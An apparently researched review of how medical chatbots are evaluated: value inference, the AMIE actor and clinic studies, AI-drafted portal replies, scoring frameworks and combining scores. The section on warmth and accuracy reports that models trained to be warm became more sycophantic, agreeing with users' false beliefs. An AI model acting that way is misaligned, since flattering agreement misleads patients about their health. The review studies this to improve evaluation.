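A model that doesn't ask patients about their values may guess them. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) examines how models infer a user's identity from stereotyped cues, and argues that users should know when this happens and be able to control it.

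Some researchers defend predicting the wishes of patients who can no longer speak for themselves. Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed in 2014 that a statistical model could do this from traits like age, gender and religion, as *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* recounts. A newer proposal is to train a language model on the patient's own digital records. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* defends this approach and notes that relatives often predict patients' wishes wrongly. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, objects that people can read the records directly if they reveal what the patient wanted, and that otherwise the model relies on patterns in the population and makes them sound personal.

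Neither side's argument justifies a chatbot guessing a user's values when it could ask. Evaluators can test for such guessing by changing only the patient's religion or job, keeping the stated preference fixed, and checking that the advice stays the same.

#### When patient and family differ

In many countries, a relative who decides for an incapacitated patient must choose what the patient would have chosen rather than what the relative prefers. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* calls this substituted judgment. Customs vary more when patients can decide for themselves. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) describes a framework that treats the family as a decision-making unit and finds that research on medical language models has rarely considered such questions.

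*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) includes a useful test question in which a patient doubts a prescribed treatment, the doctor has dismissed their concerns, and the family says that questioning doctors is inappropriate. Telling every such patient to insist on their own view would impose one culture's default, but telling them to obey could silence someone with a good reason to object. The model could ask how much say the patient wants the family to have. Evaluators could write one version in which the patient wants the family to decide, which is also a patient preference, and another in which only the family wants this.

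#### Requests that conflict with the evidence

One person might decline chemotherapy because six more months of life aren't worth the nausea to them, and another because they believe herbs will cure the cancer. A good answer would respect the judgement about nausea but correct the belief about herbs before leaving the decision to the patient. Basu's measure of average change can't distinguish these cases, because it counts any large change after a patient asks for natural treatment as sensitivity, even if the patient is mistaken about what natural treatment can do.

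*Cancer-Myth* (2025) directly tests whether models correct false assumptions in cancer patients' questions. Evaluators could score the correction separately from respect for the patient's choice. They should also allow for patients who are right, since Zhao and colleagues point out that families affected by a rare disease sometimes know facts about it that their doctors don't.

### Should a model recommend anything?

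In 1992, Ezekiel and Linda Emanuel described four ways for doctors to advise patients. Zohny, Allen and colleagues had GPT-4 imitate each approach in *Which AI doctor would you like to see?* (2025). Here is how each might sound in the cancer example.

| Approach | The adviser's role | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Paternalistic | Decide what is best | "You should start treatment." |
| Informative | Give the facts and leave the choice to the patient | "Treatment adds about six months but causes side effects." |
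| Interpretive | Help patients work out what they value | "What would the side effects stop you from doing?" |
| Deliberative | Discuss which values matter most, and perhaps persuade | "You want more time with your children. Would you try it for a month?" |

Critics of AI recommendations worry about "machine paternalism". Zohny and colleagues cite the complaint that IBM's Watson for Oncology ranked treatments by how much they lengthened life, not by quality of life. In the cancer example, such a system would recommend treatment to everyone. Some ethicists therefore want medical AI to adapt to what different patients value.

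Laying out the options also has drawbacks. Some patients feel overwhelmed and want clear guidance, and participants in Bean and colleagues' trial could barely tell a chatbot's good suggestions from its bad ones. An adviser who only provides information may also leave a false assumption unchallenged.

Zohny and colleagues suggest letting patients choose the approach, but warn that people may pick one that reinforces their habits. Someone who tends to defer to authority might choose the paternalistic adviser and never examine what they want. The choice can also affect which treatment the adviser recommends. In their example of a woman with breast cancer, the paternalistic doctor recommended removing the whole breast, while the deliberative one recommended removing only the tumour, followed by radiation. GPT-4 wrote both the doctor's and the patient's lines, so the example doesn't show how real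 patients would respond.

Another position is that the model should prepare patients for a decision and leave the recommendation to a clinician. *An LLM-based decision aid for collaborative decision-making in juvenile idiopathic arthritis* offers preliminary support from a small feasibility study. The aid seemed to help patients reflect on their preferences, but its treatment recommendations often differed from the specialists'. The specialists' ratings also varied, so some of the differences may have been acceptable variation rather than errors.

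People without easy access to a doctor may still need more than preparation, so a model could give them a conditional recommendation: "If you would give up six months to avoid these side effects, declining treatment is reasonable. If you would put up with them for the extra time, I'd suggest accepting." This advice is clear without assuming what the patient values, and evaluators can check it against both the 0.9 patient and the 0.6 patient.

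## Whole conversations: patient actors and systems in use

A score for a single answer leaves out everything that depends on how the patient replies. The person with back pain might read answer B, the plain-language reply, and write, "So I take the acetaminophen first and the ibuprofen after?" They think B told them to take both, and a good chatbot would correct this. Or they might mention that the last painkiller they took put them in hospital. "I'm sorry your back is hurting" would then fail to address their fear of the tablets. B also gave its advice without first asking about kidney disease.

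Evaluators have to follow the whole conversation to see whether a chatbot asks questions before advising, repairs misunderstandings and responds to what someone has just said. They can hire actors to play patients or study a system that real patients and clinicians are using.

### Examinations with patient actors

Medical schools test conversation skills with the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE). Candidates move through timed stations where trained actors play patients with set stories. Google researchers have used this format to test AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), an experimental system that interviews patients, suggests diagnoses and discusses next steps.

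The first comparison, *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024, published in *Nature* in 2025), used 149 scenarios from Canada, the United Kingdom and India. Actors held typed conversations with AMIE and with a primary care physician, in random order and without knowing which was which. The actors and a group of specialist physicians then rated both, and AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate.

Later studies made the task more realistic. In *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (2025), patient actors could upload skin photos, laboratory results and electrocardiograms. *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* compared AMIE with 21 primary care physicians on 100 scenarios that each ran over several visits. According to Google, AMIE matched the physicians on overall management reasoning and scored higher on the precision of its plans and on following guidelines.

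The researchers took their communication items from existing tools for assessing doctors.

| Source of the items | What they cover |
|---|---|
| General Medical Council Patient Questionnaire | Politeness, listening, putting the patient at ease, explaining the condition, honesty, confidentiality |
| Practical Assessment of Clinical Examination Skills | Understanding and addressing concerns, empathy, maintaining the patient's welfare |
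| Patient-Centered Communication Best Practice | Building rapport and partnership |

These items suit whole conversations better than a one-item empathy scale does. For example, "addressing concerns" makes sense only if the patient has had a chance to raise some.

#### The video comparison

The latest actor study tested a version of AMIE that could speak and see the patient. Nagda, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations*, used 100 scenarios prepared by an OSCE laboratory in North America. Fifteen professional actors played the patients in conversations with AMIE by video, AMIE by text chat and ten physicians by video. The actors rated each conversation, and twenty other physicians rated the recordings using the general items and a 20-point checklist written for each case. These are the physician raters' scores for the two video groups,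 out of 100%.

| | AMIE | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 82% | 71% |
| Fostering the relationship | 80% | 69% |
| Communication (case checklist) | 85% | 68% |
| History-taking (case checklist) | 86% | 78% |
| Guiding the patient through an examination | 72% | 39% |

The actors were less impressed with AMIE. They preferred it to the physicians for assessing and explaining their condition, but their ratings of the two for empathy and addressing concerns did not differ significantly. They slightly preferred the physicians for rapport and partnership, although those differences could also be due to chance.

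In studies of isolated replies, by contrast, chatbots usually scored much higher than physicians on empathy. One explanation is that the physicians could talk this time. Nagda and colleagues note that earlier text-chat studies may have underestimated physicians, who are more used to telephone and video. The conversations also lasted about equally long, 8.9 minutes with AMIE and 9.3 with the physicians, whereas ChatGPT's forum replies were four times as long as the doctors'. But the actors could probably tell which conversations were with an AI, and people give the same words lower empathy scores when they think a chatbot wrote them.

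The comparison still wasn't quite fair to the physicians. They had to turn their cameras off because AMIE couldn't appear on video, so they got no credit for nodding or looking concerned.

#### Sounding empathetic and noticing distress

Actors described AMIE's empathy as consistent and its manner as unhurried. Consistent empathy isn't necessarily responsive, since a system could sound equally sympathetic whatever the patient said. Nagda and colleagues also tested AMIE on short clips of particular signs, and it scored only 29% on those about a patient's mood and emotional expression. That figure can't be compared directly with the physician raters' 82% for empathy, because each clip tested one skill in isolation and a language model graded the responses. Still, a system that often misses visible distress can evidently earn a high empathy rating, perhaps because most of the scenarios didn't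 depend on spotting it.

The recordings also showed AMIE failing to correct misunderstandings. In one, AMIE asked to see the patient's right knee move, the patient moved the left one, and AMIE didn't notice. Silences while the system was processing occasionally confused patients, and AMIE sometimes didn't mention warning signs that call for urgent care. A rater who saw only the final advice would have missed the knee mix-up and the silences.

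### What actors can and can't stand in for

Unlike most real patients, actors can present the same case to both a physician and a model, with a diagnosis agreed in advance. They can also simulate an emergency without endangering anyone.

But an actor has learned which symptoms belong to the story, whereas a real patient may forget the important one, mention irrelevant ones or get annoyed by repeated questions. Some signs can't be acted, and Nagda and colleagues excluded children, skin conditions and examinations that would invade privacy. An actor also has nothing at stake when judging whether to trust the system, because the private medical details are fictional and the actor won't have to take any recommended medicine.

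Typed chat also distorts ratings. *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* warns that its results don't represent usual practice in telemedicine. In the video study, actors rated video above text for getting their concerns across (89% against 79%) and for feeling understood (90% against 81%), though their ratings of AMIE's behaviour didn't differ significantly between the two. A low score for "feeling understood" may therefore partly reflect the use of typed chat. Some actors preferred text for sensitive subjects because nobody nearby could overhear.

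#### Patients played by language models

A language model can play the patient for far less money, which makes it practical to test every new version of a system. Nagda and colleagues used simulated patients this way during development. On 20 scenarios graded by another language model, the full system earned 87% of the points on case checklists, compared with 71% for a version without the component that plans the conversation.

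Simulated patients are better suited to comparing versions of a system than to predicting how people will fare with it. In this test, the simulator described physical signs in captions, such as a note that the patient was wincing while pressing the lower right abdomen. AMIE therefore received written descriptions of signs that it would have to detect on video. In the Oxford-led trial by Bean and colleagues, simulated patients also did much better than the real participants.

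Large studies of ordinary users avoid the problem of scripted symptoms. Google Research's *SymptomAI* describes a randomised study in which 13,917 people each discussed their symptoms with one of five experimental interviewers. The study recruited everyday patients because they vary in medical literacy and often give incomplete information, which the paper says other evaluations don't capture.

### AMIE with real patients

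Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested AMIE at a primary care clinic in Boston between April and November 2025. One hundred adults completed a typed conversation with it up to five days before an urgent care appointment. AMIE asked about their problem and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss at the visit. Their clinician received the transcript and a summary. Schaekermann (2026), in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*, announced the journal publication in October.

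A physician watched every conversation live and had instructions to stop it if the patient was in danger or became very distressed, if the advice could cause harm, or if the patient asked. No conversation met these criteria. With only 100 conversations, the true rate of stopped conversations could still be about 3%, which would mean many in a service with thousands of users.

Conversations that no supervisor stopped could still contain mistakes. Brodeur and colleagues describe three in which the supervisor clarified or corrected something. In one, AMIE had told a patient that a past operation was still in the future. *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (Live Well News, 2026), which covers the published version, reports that supervisors corrected or added to as many as six conversations.

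#### Patients were less generous than physicians

Physicians rated AMIE higher than patients did on understanding concerns, addressing concerns, empathy and maintaining the patient's welfare. Most patients still rated it favourably, and those who gave interviews often called it empathetic and easy to understand. But patients' ratings tended to be lower than those from patient actors in earlier AMIE studies.

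The widest gap between actors and patients was in trust. Fewer than half the patients felt that AMIE would keep their information confidential or that it was honest and trustworthy. The patients were sharing their own medical histories, so they had a reason to care about confidentiality that the actors didn't. The earlier studies also used different versions of AMIE and different tasks, so the change from actors to patients may not be the only reason for the gap.

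The physicians' and patients' ratings may both be too high. The eight physicians who rated the conversations also co-wrote the paper, and Google's parent company paid for the study. Patients knew that a doctor was watching. They filled in their questionnaires after that doctor had spoken to them, answered their questions and corrected any errors, so some of their satisfaction may be due to the doctor.

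#### Effects on the visit

Studying a system in a working clinic can reveal effects on staff that an actor study can't. Clinicians completed 60 questionnaires, and in 16 they said they hadn't had a chance to read the transcript or summary. In the other 44, clinicians called it helpful for preparing in 33 and said in 25 that it had definitely or probably changed what they did. In interviews, clinicians said that patients arrived with their thoughts in order, which left more time for discussing what to do. Some found the extra reading inefficient because it came at a different time from their usual preparation and made them review the same patient twice.

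The study had no comparison group, so nobody knows how the visits would have gone without AMIE. The patients were also a selected group. The clinic scheduled 1,452 urgent care visits during the study, and 140 eligible patients agreed to take part. They had to have English as their main language and own a computer, and the researchers excluded cases involving pregnancy, mental health problems or a need for emergency care. People over 60 made more than half of all the visits, but about half the participants were under 50. Supervisors reported that older patients often needed more time because they typed slowly and had longer medical histories.

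Brodeur and colleagues checked patients' records eight weeks later to establish the final diagnosis, not to see whether anyone's health had improved. AMIE's list included that diagnosis in 90% of cases. Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* announces a randomised trial with the healthcare provider Included Health, which would supply the missing comparison.

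### Drafted replies to patients' messages

Many health systems let patients write to their doctors through an online portal, and some now use language models to draft the replies. A clinician can edit the draft, send it as it is or ignore it. Clinicians can use the drafts they think are good, so their choices give evaluators evidence of quality that a rating scale does not.

In July 2026, Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* reported that physicians may spend longer correcting AI drafts than writing their own replies. The underlying study, *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), supports a narrower conclusion.

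Seegmiller and colleagues compared models' drafts with clinicians' replies to the same messages. A program counted how much of each draft matched the clinician's reply, how much the clinician would have to delete and how much they would have to add. Precision is the share of the draft worth keeping, and recall is the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already contains. The overall score combines them:

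edit-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If a draft has ten sentences, the clinician's reply has four, and two match, precision is 0.2, recall is 0.5 and edit-F1 is 0.29. The results come from one set of messages.

| Who wrote the draft | Precision | Recall | Edit-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three small models, basic prompt | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, basic prompt | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
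| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompt describing what good replies contain | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| Another clinician | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

The researchers interpret 0.26 as a 26% reduction in editing, so by their measure the best drafts would save work. The concern about extra work seems to come from the 74% of editing that would remain. Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author, told Dartmouth that editing three-quarters of a message may take more effort than writing a new one, and guessed that drafts need to require less than 30% editing to help much. Nobody timed a clinician editing these drafts, because the hospital did not allow the models to be used for live messages.

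The last row of the table shows that one clinician's reply was no closer to a colleague's than Gemini's draft was. Much of the "editing" behind a low score therefore reflects differences between clinicians rather than errors by the model. The measure also counts deleting a sentence and adding one as equal work, although deleting a harmless pleasantry takes a second and spotting a wrong dose may take a minute.

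#### Advice where a clinician would ask

The content of the drafts is more revealing than the overall score. Seegmiller and colleagues estimated how many of the three small models' drafts contained each kind of content, before and after they trained the models to write more like clinicians.

| Content | Clinicians | Drafts before training | Drafts after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 85% | 94% | 99% |
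| Questions about symptoms | 36% | 2% | 29% |
| Questions about medication | 30% | 5% | 20% |
| Medical assessment | 34% | 89% | 28% |
| Medical plan | 19% | 82% | 31% |

The untrained models almost always offered an assessment and a plan but hardly ever asked about symptoms. In an example from Dartmouth, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux was worried about constant nausea. The draft suggested that the medication might require changes to her diet. The physician deleted this and asked whether she could be pregnant.

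The physician's reply is better because it asks a question, and the right advice depends on the patient's answer. A leaflet checklist would still favour the draft, because the checklist gives no credit for questions.

The gap in question-asking may be smaller in ordinary practice. Paid experts wrote two of the three sets of clinicians' replies with a list of desirable content in front of them that included questions, and busy clinicians may ask less often. The drafts expressed empathy at least as often as the clinicians did, which agrees with the ratings of isolated answers.

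### Drafts in daily use

In studies of live systems, clinicians ignored many drafts, though the rate depended on the hospital and on how use was defined. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals in New York from October 2023 to August 2024. They used 19.4% of the drafts, and improvements to the prompt raised the rate from 12% to 20%. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, the first such study at a non-English-speaking hospital, clinicians started from the draft 58% of the time. Some then deleted more than 90% of it, so starting from a draft doesn't mean the clinician found it useful.

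*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of drafted replies, most of which used simulated or de-identified messages. Raters often judged the drafts at least as clear and informative as clinicians' own replies, and several studies found them more empathetic. Despite these ratings, adoption was low in live trials, and clinicians nearly always edited a draft before sending it.

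#### Time saved and time added

In New York, AI drafts cut response times by 7%, or about 20 seconds per message, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*. But the system wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% that never received a reply. The researchers estimate that reading both the draft and the patient's message takes 135% longer than reading the message alone, according to TechTarget.

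A rough calculation shows that reading unneeded drafts could easily cancel out the time saved. Out of 100 messages, 20 would get a reply, and saving 20 seconds on each would save 400 seconds in total. Clinicians would lose the same 400 seconds if they glanced at each of the 80 unneeded drafts for five seconds. The researchers couldn't tell how often clinicians read these drafts, so the net effect on time is unknown. Drafting only when a message is likely to need a reply would avoid most of the lost time.

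*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* reports a similar result at one hospital. Clinicians who kept a reasonable part of the draft wrote their replies faster, but they spent longer reading before they began, and their total time stayed about the same. The drafts may not have caused the faster writing, because clinicians choose which drafts to keep and may keep more of them when the question is simple and the reply would have been quick anyway.

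One of the earliest trials, described in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, had already found this pattern. Tai-Seale and colleagues examined 10,679 replies and compared physicians who had GPT-4 drafts with others who didn't yet have them. Access to drafts increased reading time, left reply time unchanged and made replies significantly longer. Physicians kept the pleasantries but rewrote much of the substance, and some found the tone too nice. Warmth that raises the score of an isolated answer can therefore make a message longer without saving the clinician any work.

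Clinicians may still value the drafts. Many in the scoping review felt less burdened, even though objective time savings were inconsistent. Starting from a draft may be less tiring than starting from a blank page, which time measurements wouldn't show.

All these figures describe staff. They don't measure whether the messages became easier to read, or whether patients were more satisfied or healthier. Longer messages could help a patient who wants an explanation but hinder one who struggles with reading. To find out, a hospital would have to measure the reading level of the messages it sent and ask patients about them. Even then, a good result wouldn't show that the model's draft alone was good enough, because patients receive a mixture of the model's words and the clinician's.

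### Errors that reach the patient

Hospitals rely on clinicians to catch mistakes in AI-generated drafts. Biro and colleagues tested this in a 2025 simulation, which PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises. Twenty primary care physicians used drafts to answer 18 patient messages, and four of the drafts contained a planted error. At least 13 physicians missed each error. On average, the physicians missed two-thirds of the errors, and only one addressed all four.

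According to Medical Economics, one draft treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug. Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft unedited. Yet 90% said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use.

The physicians were answering invented messages, so they may have been less careful than they would be with their own patients. But they had only 18 messages to answer and no patients waiting, which may have made them more careful. The researchers could count the errors physicians missed because they had planted those errors themselves, whereas in a live system nobody knows in advance which drafts are wrong.

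That makes usage figures hard to interpret. If a physician sends a draft unchanged, the hospital's records show it as used, with no editing and very little time spent, whether the draft was excellent or the physician overlooked a dangerous mistake. To tell these cases apart, a hospital could have a second clinician check a random sample of sent messages, including unedited ones, against the patients' charts.

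## Combining the scores in one evaluation protocol

No single instrument covers all six qualities, so anyone comparing two chatbots has to use several and decide what to do when the results conflict. Published frameworks cover what to measure in much more detail than how to combine the results.

### What the published frameworks specify

Google's 2023 evaluation of Med-PaLM, a language model for medical questions, set an early pattern for combining scores. Clinicians judged the answers for errors, omissions, reasoning, bias, and the likelihood and severity of harm. *CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) lists the evaluation as using 12 criteria on 140 questions with one rater, which left no way to measure agreement between raters. Five people in India without medical training also rated how helpful and actionable the answers were.

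*A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* derives QUEST from a review of 142 studies. QUEST has 17 dimensions under five headings, which cover the information in an answer, the model's reasoning, its style, possible harm and users' trust. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Smodiš, Ivanišević and colleagues (2025) introduced M-LEAF, which has eight "pillars" and scores everything from 0 to 5.

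| | Med-PaLM axes | QUEST | M-LEAF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readability | No | Yes, as part of clarity | Yes, as clarity and terminology, with a formula as a secondary measure |
| Usefulness | Yes | Yes | No |
| Actionability | Yes | Only as part of usefulness | Yes, for recommended next steps |
| Empathy | No | Yes | Yes |
| Uncertainty communication | No | Partly, as awareness of the model's limits | Yes, as calibration and deferring to a clinician |
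| Alignment with patient values | No | No | No |
| Who rates | Clinicians, plus lay raters for usefulness and actionability | People who resemble the system's users | Mostly clinicians, even for empathy |

None of the three has a dimension for patient values. *MedPI* (2026), a newer framework, comes closer with "personalization", which covers how well responses fit a patient's context, concerns and needs. But a response could seem personal by mentioning what the patient wants without adjusting its advice.

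QUEST recommends reporting a mean or median for each dimension, but it gives no weights for the dimensions and no rule for handling a system that scores high on empathy and low on accuracy. It recommends sample sizes of 100 answers for patient education and at least 130 for clinical uses. These figures come from the 75th percentile of sample sizes in earlier studies, so they reflect common practice rather than the number of answers needed for a reliable comparison.

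M-LEAF lets evaluators weight the scores to suit patients or clinicians if they publish the weights. Under its rules, a system is unfit for use if it scores below 1 on any dimension. Setting a minimum is sound, but this one is very low. An error rate of 10% to 20% earns a score of 1, so a system that gave unsafe advice in 15% of its answers would not be judged unfit on that basis.

M-LEAF has also had little testing. In its main pilot, final-year medical students rated GPT-4o and HomeDOCtor, a Slovenian assistant built on GPT-4o, using 100 written cases. Both scored high, with no significant differences. The raters never scored the same outputs, so their agreement is unknown.

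#### Reporting guidance

*Reporting Guideline for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* (CHART Collaborative, 2025) lists what researchers should disclose but doesn't prescribe what to measure. Its checklist of 12 items and 39 subitems covers the model's version, the prompts, the dates, every answer, the standard for success, who the raters were, and whether they knew which chatbot they were rating. According to the EQUATOR Network, which keeps a registry of such guidelines, six journals published CHART simultaneously.

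CHART requires none of the six qualities. A study in which one surgeon rated empathy from 1 to 5 could comply by describing that method. The guideline is still useful because this reporting lets readers see how weak the evidence is. The collaborative's earlier review of 137 studies found that fewer than 40% reported key details such as the date of the search or the number of chat sessions. CHART doesn't cover randomised trials, which need their own reporting guideline as well.

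### Warmth and accuracy

Weights matter because the six qualities can conflict. The best-known evidence is *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026). Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's mistaken belief.

The researchers took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in a warmer tone while keeping their meaning. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies and tested each model before and after on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medical exam questions.

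Warm training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average and by 8.6 points on the medical questions. The increase was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and 11 points when they stated a wrong belief. The paper's summary gives 10 to 30 points, well above these averages. A message such as "I'm so miserable with this back. Ibuprofen is safe with lisinopril, isn't it?" combines sadness with a wrong belief.

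Ibrahim and colleagues also checked other explanations. Warm answers were shorter, but the effect was still 7.0 points after adjusting for length. When they trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold tone, error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than the original models'. Instructing a model to be warm, without training it, had smaller and less consistent effects.

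#### Is warmth to blame?

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that much of the damage comes from the training data. They trained three models on 15,870 conversations from the same source, once with the original replies and once with warm ones.

| Model | Measure | Before training | Original replies | Warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
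| Llama 3.1 8B | Medical exam | 59% | 57% | 56% |
| | Empathy in counselling | 3.47 | 3.25 | 4.28 |
| Qwen3 8B | Medical exam | 66% | 63% | 62% |
| | Empathy in counselling | 3.95 | 3.04 | 4.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Medical exam | 68% | 58% | 59% |
| | Empathy in counselling | 3.55 | 3.19 | 4.49 |

Medical accuracy fell almost equally with either kind of reply, so the warm tone can't explain most of the loss in this experiment. But Shi and colleagues used nearly ten times as many conversations as Ibrahim and colleagues, which may have changed the models more, regardless of tone.

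In their next experiment, they trained the same models on 4,803 examples chosen to resemble the tests, which should reduce the damage from exposure to unfamiliar material. Most scores did hold up better. But training on warm replies throughout lowered all three models' scores on a test of honesty under pressure, from 50% to 27% for Llama, 31% to 22% for Qwen and 68% to 55% for DeepSeek. Matching the tone to the task, with warmth kept for emotional support, gave higher scores than warmth throughout, at 42%, 51% and 62%. The test has only 125 items, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. Together, the two papers suggest that retraining does some harm by itself and that indiscriminate warmth can add to it.

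Instructing a model to be stricter can make it too cold. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. With ordinary instructions, they were often sycophantic but rarely cold. An instruction to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in all eight, but seven more often failed to validate users appropriately. In a smaller test, even an instruction that explicitly allowed warmth increased these failures in two of four assistants.

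### Caveats, length and a clear next step

Full caveats make an answer longer. The version of the ibuprofen answer that gives kidney disease and water tablets as reasons for doubt has 44 words, compared with 34 for B, and doesn't mention acetaminophen. Adding B's sentence about acetaminophen brings it to 54. Someone in pain might stop reading before the end, so the writer also has to choose whether to put the warning or the next step first.

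Cutting an answer can remove useful facts, and models that Qiu and colleagues trained to write more readable answers did leave some out. Patients may also tolerate some extra length. In *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Model and Physician-Generated Responses*, patients rated the length of answers to questions about weight-loss surgery on a scale where 3 was ideal. Models' answers averaged 3.4, slightly too long, and physicians' averaged 2.4, slightly too short. The models' answers scored higher for completeness (4.5 against 3.4 out of 5), so patients seem to have found most of the extra words worthwhile.

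### Rewrites that improve several qualities

Rewriting can improve several qualities at once. In the study by Barone and colleagues, language models rewrote official health text while staying close to its meaning, and patients found the rewrites easier to understand and more trustworthy.

*Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* reports a similar result for end-of-life care. Physicians either wrote explanations for simulated intensive care cases themselves or revised a model's draft. The revised drafts scored 0.3 points higher for medical validity and 1.1 points higher for empathy on five-point scales. Raters saw only the final texts, so the study can't separate the effect of the draft from that of a second pass at the wording. None of the medical raters was a board-certified intensive care specialist.

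These results are compatible with the warmth experiments. A poorly worded text such as A can be improved in every way. Replacing it with B makes the answer easier to read and act on while keeping the main warning. B has less room to improve because its remaining faults are mostly omissions, which take more words to fix. Rewriting can also introduce errors. *Patients Prefer Human Empathy, but Not Always Human Wording* cites a study that found potentially harmful problems in a minority of AI-generated discharge instructions.

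### How weights and minimums change the ranking

When no system leads on every quality, the ranking depends on which qualities the evaluator values most. *Information quality, readability, and empathy of AI-generated public mental health information* compared eight models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the most readable answers in five of six topic areas, but psychiatrists rated Gemini 3.0 Pro highest for empathy.

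Here are invented scores out of 100 for two imaginary systems, both of which have passed a check for accuracy.

| Quality | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Readability | 90 | 65 |
| Usefulness | 80 | 75 |
| Actionability | 85 | 70 |
| Empathy | 90 | 60 |
| Uncertainty communication | 45 | 80 |
| Alignment with patient values | 60 | 70 |
| Average with equal weights | 75 | 70 |

With equal weights, X scores highest by five points. An evaluator who puts safety first might instead require at least 60 for both actionability and uncertainty communication, because a reader who misses a serious doubt could be harmed. X fails the requirement for uncertainty communication, so only Y qualifies.

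Patients could also choose the weights. Someone with a sore back who finds reading difficult might choose different weights from someone deciding whether to have cancer treatment.

| | Patient with back pain | Patient with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Readability | 30% | 10% |
| Usefulness | 15% | 15% |
| Actionability | 30% | 10% |
| Empathy | 15% | 5% |
| Uncertainty communication | 5% | 30% |
| Alignment with patient values | 5% | 30% |
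| Score for X | 83.3 | 65.5 |
| Score for Y | 68.3 | 72.8 |

X is much better for the patient with back pain, and Y is better for the patient with cancer. If the minimum also applies, it rules out X even for the patient with back pain. That may be justified, because readers can't easily tell when a friendly, easy-to-read answer has left out an important uncertainty. But the evaluator is then overruling the patient and should say so.

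Minimums can be as arbitrary as weights. X would pass if the minimum were 45, and no experiment shows that it should be 60. A minimum is easier to defend when it refers to something concrete, such as "no more than one answer in 200 omits an urgent warning", than to a point on a rating scale.

Combining scores also requires a judgement about how to convert between scales, even with equal weights, because ten points on a readability formula and ten points on an empathy rating don't represent equal benefits to a patient. Converting scores into coarse bands loses information too. M-LEAF gives 4 for any accuracy from 75% to 89% and 5 for anything higher, so accuracies 14 points apart can get the same score, even though a one-point difference can change it.

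### One number or a profile

A profile reports all six scores separately. It shows developers what to fix, and it lets the patient with cancer and the patient with back pain reach different conclusions from the same results. A total can hide what they need to know. *LLMEval-Med* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) ranks models by the share of their answers that are usable. DeepSeek-R1 came first overall with 64.2%, ahead of GPT-4o with 58.7%. On writing medical text, which includes patient education material, GPT-4o scored 64.6% and DeepSeek-R1 44.3%. The overall ranking would mislead a clinic choosing a model to write leaflets.

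The argument for a single score is that a hospital has to choose one system to buy, and a developer has to decide whether an update is an improvement. If the six scores are reported separately with no rule for combining them, one developer can advertise its system's empathy, another can advertise how well its system communicates uncertainty, and both can claim to have the best system. A formula fixed in advance prevents developers from basing that claim on whichever score favors them.

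Evaluators can meet both needs by publishing the profile and calculating a total only for a stated decision, using weights and minimums they chose before seeing the scores. They should also report how much the weights could change before the ranking changed. In the invented example, X leads when all six qualities have equal weight, about 17% each. Y overtakes X if uncertainty communication counts for more than 27% and the other five qualities share the rest equally, so a fairly modest change in the weights reverses the ranking.

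### Rating whole answers or single sentences

Evaluators need ratings they can trust and afford before they combine any scores. Bologna and colleagues tested two ways of collecting such ratings. They paired 100 questions from patients using a health app with three answers each, from a physician, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B, making 300 pairs. Six physicians, hired online at $25 an hour, judged correctness, relevance and whether the answer communicated risks. Three physicians judged each pair, once by rating the whole answer and once by rating up to six of its sentences separately.

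| | Whole answer | Single sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Agreement on relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Agreement on communicating risks | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| Average time per answer | 239 seconds | 460 seconds |

Rating each sentence separately improved agreement on correctness but reduced it on relevance, which makes sense because a sentence's relevance depends on the rest of the answer. Agreement on risks was low either way, and for sentence ratings it fell to 0.27 when the researchers grouped the ratings differently. Raters have to notice when a warning is missing, and they may not have the same warning in mind. The researchers suggest trying a checklist of risks.

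The Randolph's kappa of 0.90 is less impressive than it looks, because the statistic assumes that raters choosing at random would use every category equally often, and nearly all the sentences were correct. Two raters who each marked a random 95% of sentences correct and the rest incorrect would agree 90.5% of the time. With three categories, their Randolph's kappa would be 0.86, but their Cohen's kappa would be 0 because their agreement would be no better than chance.

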